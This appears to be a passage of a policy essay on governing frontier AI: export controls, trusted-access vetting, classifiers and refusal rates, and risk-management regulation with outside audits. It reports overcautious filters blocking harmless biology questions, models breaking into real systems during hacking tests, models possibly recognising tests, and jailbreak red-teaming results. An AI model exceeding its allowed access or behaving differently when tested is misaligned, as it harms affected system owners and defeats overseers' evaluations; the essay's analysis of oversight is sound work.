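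Such models also weaken the case for restricting American ones. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models account for roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That figure is not a share of the whole market, because it excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it shows that a foreign user who loses access to an American model can find a substitute, though perhaps a slightly weaker one.

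Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Most of these come before publication, while a developer is gathering what it needs to train the model. CNAS describes three sources Chinese developers use: smuggled American-designed chips, data centers in other countries, and distillation of American models. The existing chip rules address the first two.

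Several bills in Congress would go further. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, lists proposals to make advanced chips report their location, get allies to match US controls on chipmaking machines, and punish distillation. Chips and chipmaking machines are physical and come from few suppliers, so they suit export control better than weights do. Distillation happens through ordinary access to a hosted model. A developer can look for accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but a careful company can spread its questions over many accounts.

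The government can also put the developer on the Entity List. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. A listing would not by itself stop anyone from downloading a model the company had already published, but losing American supplies could make its next model harder to train.

After a model's weights are published, the best remaining way to control access is probably through the computing power needed to run it. The largest open-weight models need so much that many users rent space on a server or pay a company that hosts the model. Those companies have payment records and contracts with their customers, and some are in the United States. A rule for them would not cover anyone who owns enough hardware, including foreign governments and large criminal groups.

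Uren reports that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Chinese officials could stop a Chinese company before it published a model's weights, which American officials cannot do.

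## Vetting users and blocking outputs of AI models

In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two models for everyone because it could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Most people who use an AI model still give the developer little more than an email address and a payment card. But OpenAI and Anthropic now let customers prove who they are and what work they do, and those who pass get help that other users of the same model can't. This arrangement, usually called trusted access, complements the filters that stop dangerous answers, because a strict filter also blocks honest specialists, who then need an exemption.

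### Programs for security work

Security testers often need such exemptions. A tester hired by a bank looks for the same flaws a thief would, and may write the same code to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI began its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October, describes three tiers.

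| Tier | Who may apply | What the developer checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business registration, the applicant's work, account security | Malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also a record of security testing and background checks on staff | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code |
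| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Also a detailed review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity, intended use, account security | Fewer refusals on several general models, but not the newest |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Stronger verification and access controls | Specialized hacking models, and fewer refusals on the newest general ones |

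A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged software flaw. A small firm without such a credit needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a document from a recent job. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic doesn't describe any check on individual tests, so if a team lied about having permission, Anthropic would probably find out only from what the team asked the model to do.

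Approval loosens the filters but doesn't remove them. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and keeps its biology safeguards in place. According to OpenAI, even an approved Daybreak user often has to turn the program on for a request, and otherwise gets the standard refusals.

Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data and to allow human review of conversations its software has flagged. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so Anthropic currently limits the program there to organizations exempt from data retention. Customers may not resell their access. With separate approval, a security firm can use Claude on a client's behalf, provided the firm's own staff review the work and the client never prompts the model.

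Both companies can withdraw access. OpenAI's contract for organizations lets it suspend a customer without a refund and requires the customer to report suspected misuse immediately. An individual can also lose access to Daybreak by turning off the required account security or by no longer having a registered hardware key, a small device used to confirm who is signing in. To regain access, the person has to fix the problem and go through verification and review again.

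### Programs for biology

OpenAI's biology programs are for organizations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the research to fit the applicant's institutional mission. A hospital developing a diagnostic test would meet that condition, but a logistics company studying viruses probably wouldn't. The organization must have a way for staff to report misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

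OpenAI reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for a smaller group. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organizations with business contracts are eligible, as are academic laboratories at American universities, but buying a subscription does not give access. Under another program, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before giving it a less restricted service.

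Anthropic has also exempted some users from its filters after manually checking their organizations' legitimacy and information security. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several models. Researchers without such access have been able to use Fable 5 much less. In August 2026, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

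### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government influenced who could use an entire model. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company. The preview opened to around 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On the same day, the Commerce Department allowed certain listed organizations to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again.

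Accounts of the government's role differ. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* also describes case-by-case approval and adds that the criteria were unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about its partners' participation. If officials could reject names on OpenAI's list, each customer needed something close to a license; otherwise, OpenAI was only making a report.

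OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people defending networks. The company accepted the limit as the best route to a broad release. The administration reportedly approved that release twelve days later.

### How a model refuses

Developers first train models to refuse dangerous requests. They give the model both dangerous requests and harmless ones that look similar, and reward it for responding correctly to each. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited hacking help even when users disguise their purpose, but doesn't rely on training alone.

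The second barrier is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check text. For GPT-5.6, they check answers on hacking or biology as the model writes them. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and can then withhold the answer. A flag can also trigger a review of the account's other conversations, which OpenAI says helps distinguish persistent attackers from defenders, who often use the same technical terms.

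Anthropic's biology classifier follows a set of written rules that the company calls a constitution. When the classifier detects a restricted request, the system passes it to a less capable model. At Fable 5's launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were very likely harmless. Anthropic chose this broad filter so that it could release the model for other work without waiting weeks or months for a more precise one.

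In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the requests still passed on were harmless, or how many dangerous requests the new version missed, so the figure mainly shows how broad the original filter was.

### Published error rates

Other tests give error rates. For *OR-Bench*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, Cui and colleagues wrote 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, along with a smaller set of truly harmful ones, and tried them on models from several developers. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by either refusal rate gave the same order.

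Filters can improve on this. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers published a test of filters called classifiers on the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, using 10,000 computer-generated attempts to obtain forbidden information about weapons. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The researchers also ran the system on 5,000 ordinary conversations to measure wrongful refusals. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference small enough to be chance.

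The following month Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight forbidden questions. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels within about a week. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer version refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and that about 1,700 hours of attacks by testers had found one serious weakness. At that rate, a service that gives a billion answers a day would still refuse 500,000 of them, and many of those refusals would probably be mistakes, as with gun-blocking software in printers.

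OpenAI tested a safety monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. Testers spent about 1,000 hours collecting unsafe biological conversations, and the monitor would have blocked 98.7 percent of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the test didn't cover people who change their approach after a refusal.

The companies ran these tests on their own systems, but government testers have reached a broadly similar conclusion. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its experts needed more than seven hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

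These figures do not measure the share of real dangerous requests that get through. A developer can count the misses in a prepared test, but in daily use it learns only of those it later detects.

### The same checks on a DNA order

DNA providers also check both the order and the customer, but their software has a list of known genes to search for. An AI developer has to describe dangerous help in words and then teach a classifier to recognize it in any phrasing. The description will always cover some beneficial research. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic notes that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

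Most DNA customers also belong to an institution, whereas many people who look for software flaws work alone, so both cybersecurity programs admit individuals to their lowest tier. These individuals often have public evidence of their work, much as biologists have publications. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's filter blocked one morning and the company approved three hours later. It suggests that early approvals favored people with public work tied to an organization. Newcomers may be just as honest but have no public work yet.

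An institution can also hide the user. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that requests reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, some with ties to military institutions, and that the researchers had tried to obscure the purpose of their work. A DNA company that sells through a reseller has the same problem, but it can ask for the final customer's name before shipping the order. An AI developer would have to get the name from the platform or require the platform to vet users itself.

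AI companies also have less time to check a request. A DNA provider can hold an order for two days while it asks questions, but a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds, and an AI agent (a model that carries out a task on its own) may take hundreds of steps without anyone watching. Each step can look legitimate even if the project is dangerous, so the filter has to check the whole conversation and sometimes the account's history. This is one reason Anthropic wants to retain data from vetted users.

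A company that hosts an AI model can monitor how an approved customer uses it and cut the customer off halfway through a project. This gives AI developers one clear advantage over DNA companies, which can't monitor how a strand is used after shipping it or take it back if the customer turns out to have lied. But the AI company can't retract answers the model has already given.

### Proposals for compulsory identity checks

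Outside export controls and sanctions, developers mostly choose how carefully to vet users. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress to make screening mandatory for DNA companies. A similar statute for AI could require the host of any model above a stated capability to verify customers before giving them access to specified kinds of help. It could also require independent tests of the model's filters, as the federal DNA policy requires for screening services.

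Other proposals put the duty on cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A company can't know which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have had to answer questions too. The rule had not been finalized when President Biden left office a year later.

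Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who study AI governance, had suggested a narrower version in 2023, in which cloud companies would check only customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. This would spare nearly all businesses, and the paperwork is a reasonable demand on a customer spending many millions of dollars on chips. It would do little about someone who asks an existing model for help with a weapon, because that takes hardly any computing power.

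The two kinds of check would therefore catch different people. A cloud company can notice an unknown organization training a powerful model but may not see what the model is for, while the host of a finished model can see what users ask it. Banks have to combine similar information. They verify each customer's identity, learn the customer's normal activity and watch for departures from it. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, finds all these elements in Anthropic's cybersecurity program.

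### Privacy, exclusion and who decides

Identity checks leave behind passports and selfies that a thief would want. Combined with stored conversations, these records could also reveal which unpatched flaws a company's security team is working on. Supporters can reply that only people who want restricted help need to enroll, but that would no longer be true if a law extended the checks to ordinary use. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible organizations keep the stored data in cloud storage they control.

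Cryptography could reduce the risk further. In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. A developer could use them to limit how many accounts one person opens. But the credentials can't show that their holder is a virologist with a legitimate project, so developers would still need names and documents for the most sensitive tiers.

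The requirements also favor established organizations. Background checks, managed devices and a year-old business registration are routine for a large security company but difficult for a two-person startup. Anthropic reduces this disadvantage by aiming to decide on Defense Access within two days and letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews take longer.

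Foreign researchers have fewer ways to get access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in some regions, and says it can't approve people there. Its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers laboratories at American universities. A company may have good reasons for such limits, since it may be unable to verify documents from some countries and has to obey sanctions. But a hospital's security team in an excluded country faces the same attackers as one in Ohio. If developers accepted verification by a trusted local university or government agency, it would help some of the people now excluded.

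The objection to letting companies decide who is trustworthy is harder to answer. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. The company also removed some people from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its own verification process. It apologized and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Helton wonders whether Anthropic's checks reflect real concern about safety or a wish to avoid liability for attacks. A security firm that depends on one of these models could lose business because of a mistake it has no right to contest.

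Companies can reply that they see the misuse and understand their models, and that DNA providers make similar judgments about customers. Officials wouldn't necessarily choose customers more fairly, as the unclear criteria for GPT-5.6 suggest. It would be better to let the company make the first decision but require it to publish its criteria, explain its decisions unless doing so would help an attacker, and allow appeals to an independent reviewer. That would cost money and slow some decisions, but it seems worthwhile if access to these models becomes necessary for ordinary professional work.

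### Vetting after the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still vet the customers of its own hosted version, but not people who run a copy. The developer's classifiers are separate programs that don't come with the weights. The refusals the model learned in training do come with them, but last only until someone retrains the model.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions removed texts on hazardous biology from the training data of small models. This had little effect on the models' performance on unrelated tasks. The models also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing material. The researchers still recommended combining filtering with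 other defenses. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

Companies that host open-weight models can add filters and vet users as the original developer would. Their customers could move to a less careful host, so these measures would work much better if they were required by law than if they were voluntary. A rule for cloud companies would also need a lower threshold than the one Egan and Heim had in mind, because running a downloaded model may take only a server or two. A threshold that low would cover a great many ordinary businesses.

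## Regulating how AI developers manage risk

The filters and identity checks on AI models exist mostly because developers chose to build them. A legislature could require them one by one, but it would first have to know which safeguards each model needs. Management-based regulation leaves that decision to the company, but requires it by law to work out how its product could cause harm, write and follow a plan to prevent that harm, and keep records that an inspector can check.

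### Plans for juice and chlorine

American juice makers have worked under such a rule since the early 2000s. The Food and Drug Administration adopted it after unpasteurized apple juice made dozens of people ill in 1996 and killed a child. The rule uses a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A cider maker lists the hazards, such as bacteria on apples gathered from the ground, and identifies the step that can remove them, such as pasteurizing. It sets a minimum temperature and time for that step, records both for each batch, and decides in advance what to do with juice that misses either minimum. Each factory's plan depends on its fruit and machinery.

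Chemical plants have a similar duty under Section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, which *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) uses as one of its examples to define the approach. The section also requires a water company that keeps more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine on site to estimate how far the gas could spread in the worst case, run a program to prevent leaks, and file a plan with the Environmental Protection Agency.

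There is fairly good evidence that such rules can work. Fourteen states adopted them for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those that had to plan with those that did not. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. But the plants reported these figures themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that when states monitored plants more closely, reported releases could rise or fall, depending on whether officials could verify the reports.

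*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites a 2017 study that found foodborne illness also fell after the juice rule. However, besides requiring a plan, that rule sets a numerical target: treatment must cut the most resistant dangerous microbe at least 100,000-fold. The study therefore supports combining a plan with a fixed target, and is weaker evidence for plans alone.

Responsible Care, a voluntary version run by the chemical industry's trade association, did worse. It asks managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan and train their staff. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. The association had no effective penalties at the time.

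Nearly all this evidence concerns accidents and pollution at a company's own site. The chlorine rule doesn't require the seller to consider what a customer might do with the gas. A separate federal program required chemical facilities to plan against theft and attack until Congress let it lapse in 2023, but it too dealt with guarding the company's own stock. AI developers would have to plan for deliberate misuse by millions of customers, which is much harder.

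### Coglianese and Crum's argument by elimination

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation by ruling out the alternatives, starting with detailed rules about how to build or use a model. A regulator writing such rules would have to foresee uses that surprise even the developer and keep up with constantly changing designs and training methods. Laws that require printers to block the printing of guns support this point, because the required feature may not be feasible. But regulators have used export lists to control multipurpose mills for decades without predicting what the mills will cut. The argument is therefore a good objection to rules on how to design a model, but not to a list that triggers a review.

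A performance standard sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders. Testing whether the model records orders correctly might be enough at first, but not once the restaurant also lets it answer questions about allergens, where a mistake can kill someone. They conclude that performance standards suit narrow uses and will usually fail for a model with many uses.

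DNA screening suggests that regulators only need to define a forbidden result to test for it, even when nobody can list everything a machine is for, as with a DNA synthesizer. Federal officials will test whether screening services catch sequences of concern. A regulator could likewise measure how often a model gives real help with nerve agents, whatever else the model does. Such tests would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, but a company that keeps looking for new dangers might find some of them.

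In their view, disclosure is weak because companies can tune a model to score well on the published tests and ordinary customers can't understand much of the technical documents. Customers' lack of expertise matters less if the disclosures go to experts. Reports of pill press sales, for example, go to DEA investigators rather than to consumers.

Liability applies after the harm, and a victim may struggle to show whether the developer, the company that adapted the model or the user caused it. The law on possessing drug-making equipment can also apply too late to prevent harm.

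Coglianese and Crum call management-based regulation arguably the only strategy equipped for a technology this varied. Developers would have to search for harmful uses, attack their own models to find weaknesses, fix what they found and repeat the process, while officials or outside auditors checked their work. In a companion article, they add that a developer with a bad record might need a regulator to approve its risk management plan. They also accept some fixed rules alongside the plan, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to someone who asks about self-harm.

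The argument for ruling out the other methods of regulation is mostly convincing, but it doesn't prove that regulating risk management is good enough. A cider maker knows which bacteria to worry about and what temperature kills them. AI developers have no comparably reliable way to remove the dangers, and may not know all of them. But if they host the model, they can at least revise their risk management plan as they see how people use it.

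### The European duties

The European Union already regulates the most capable models partly in this way. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that depends mainly on training compute. Developers must test these models, including by trying to break their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties.

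The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused that year, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way.

A signatory writes two main kinds of document. Its safety framework explains how it will evaluate models, what level of risk it will accept, and who in the company is responsible. For each model, it also writes a report with the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Every signatory has to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for others. This approach is close to what Coglianese and Crum recommend, but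 adds a short compulsory list of dangers.

The main reader is the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and the public may see only a summary. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model, even if the model has caused no harm.

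### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but doesn't require it to use any.

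The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain causes count, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
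| General plan | Framework sent to the AI Office | Framework published online and reviewed yearly |
| Each new model | Report to the AI Office | Public report by the time of release |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

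California relies more on public readers such as journalists, researchers and competitors, who can compare a company's framework with what it does. The company may black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why. Late amendments to the bill took assessments of the risks from internally used models out of the public reports, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

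The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full duties. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which covers violations such as failing to publish a framework or report an incident, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue on their own behalf. This right may matter more than the fine, because an employee can know that a published plan isn't being followed long before an official does.

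A developer also breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its older voluntary safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Management-based regulation is supposed to provide flexibility, but here it lets the company choose how much of its own policy the state can enforce.

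### When the company assesses itself

Under both laws, the company that profits from a model is also the first to judge whether it is safe. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because they have too much to lose by falling behind. This pressure can distort an assessment even if no one lies, because tired employees facing a launch date may stop looking for problems once the results seem acceptable.

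Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is one of the most detailed self-assessments so far. Its 186 pages cover weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. Its case on misalignment consists of a series of claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also describes new thresholds that Anthropic had set for itself on automated research and novel weapons, so the company was assessing itself against standards it had changed.

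The report rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier. A company trying only to look good would probably have left that out, but Anthropic's own monitoring had still missed the gap for most of a year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples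 that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both parties rated the risk "low", but their reasons matter more to an official than the rating, because reassurance based on one model's limits may not apply to the next model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was similarly mixed. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

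### Outside auditors and their access

Preparing for outside review can help a developer find incidents that its own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models, which had been told they were in a simulation, broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The company had searched about 141,000 records. In August, while gathering material for METR, its staff found records the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

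The terms of access determine how much an auditor can learn. The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. On October 15 the company announced it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine.

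Better access has also meant more secrets to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment much as they previously relied on Anthropic's. A government inspector could read the same material under a legal duty of secrecy like the one that binds bank examiners.

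Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't one, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. METR itself discloses the ties. The reviews show that friendly evaluators can still publish unwelcome findings, but the point about authority is hard to answer. Voluntary auditors lack the legal power that regulators have. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, and under the AI Act a developer that refuses the Commission access to a model risks a fine.

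Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Just as an inspector at a juice factory can compare the temperature log with the plan, an inspector at an AI company can check whether staff ran the tests they promised, but may be unable to say whether passing those tests makes the model safe.

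### Making the plan part of a license

Some governments already make permission conditional on duties to manage risk. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in return for security commitments. But the two sides settled the terms privately and under pressure, and other developers could not know what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

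A statute could do this more openly. It could require every developer above a compute threshold to file a plan and let inspectors check it, much as in Europe. A developer would need a license only if tests found specified dangerous abilities in its model, or if it wanted to publish the weights of a model that had them. The licensing officer would then have a record to review, and could make the developer's own safeguards binding, including a trusted-access program for vetted users.

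Published weights deserve the stricter treatment because a plan depends on the ability to correct mistakes. A juice maker can recall a contaminated batch, but a developer can't recall published weights, so the plan can only work before release.

Licensing would also make the scientific gap more serious, because officials who don't know what good evidence looks like may approve every well-written plan or reject developers arbitrarily. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad safety principles and close supervision, then writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. Some duties don't need to wait for better knowledge. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests making developers document their computing resources, their incidents and any procedures for shutting a model down. An inspector can verify much of this today, and the records would help a regulator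 decide what a license should require.
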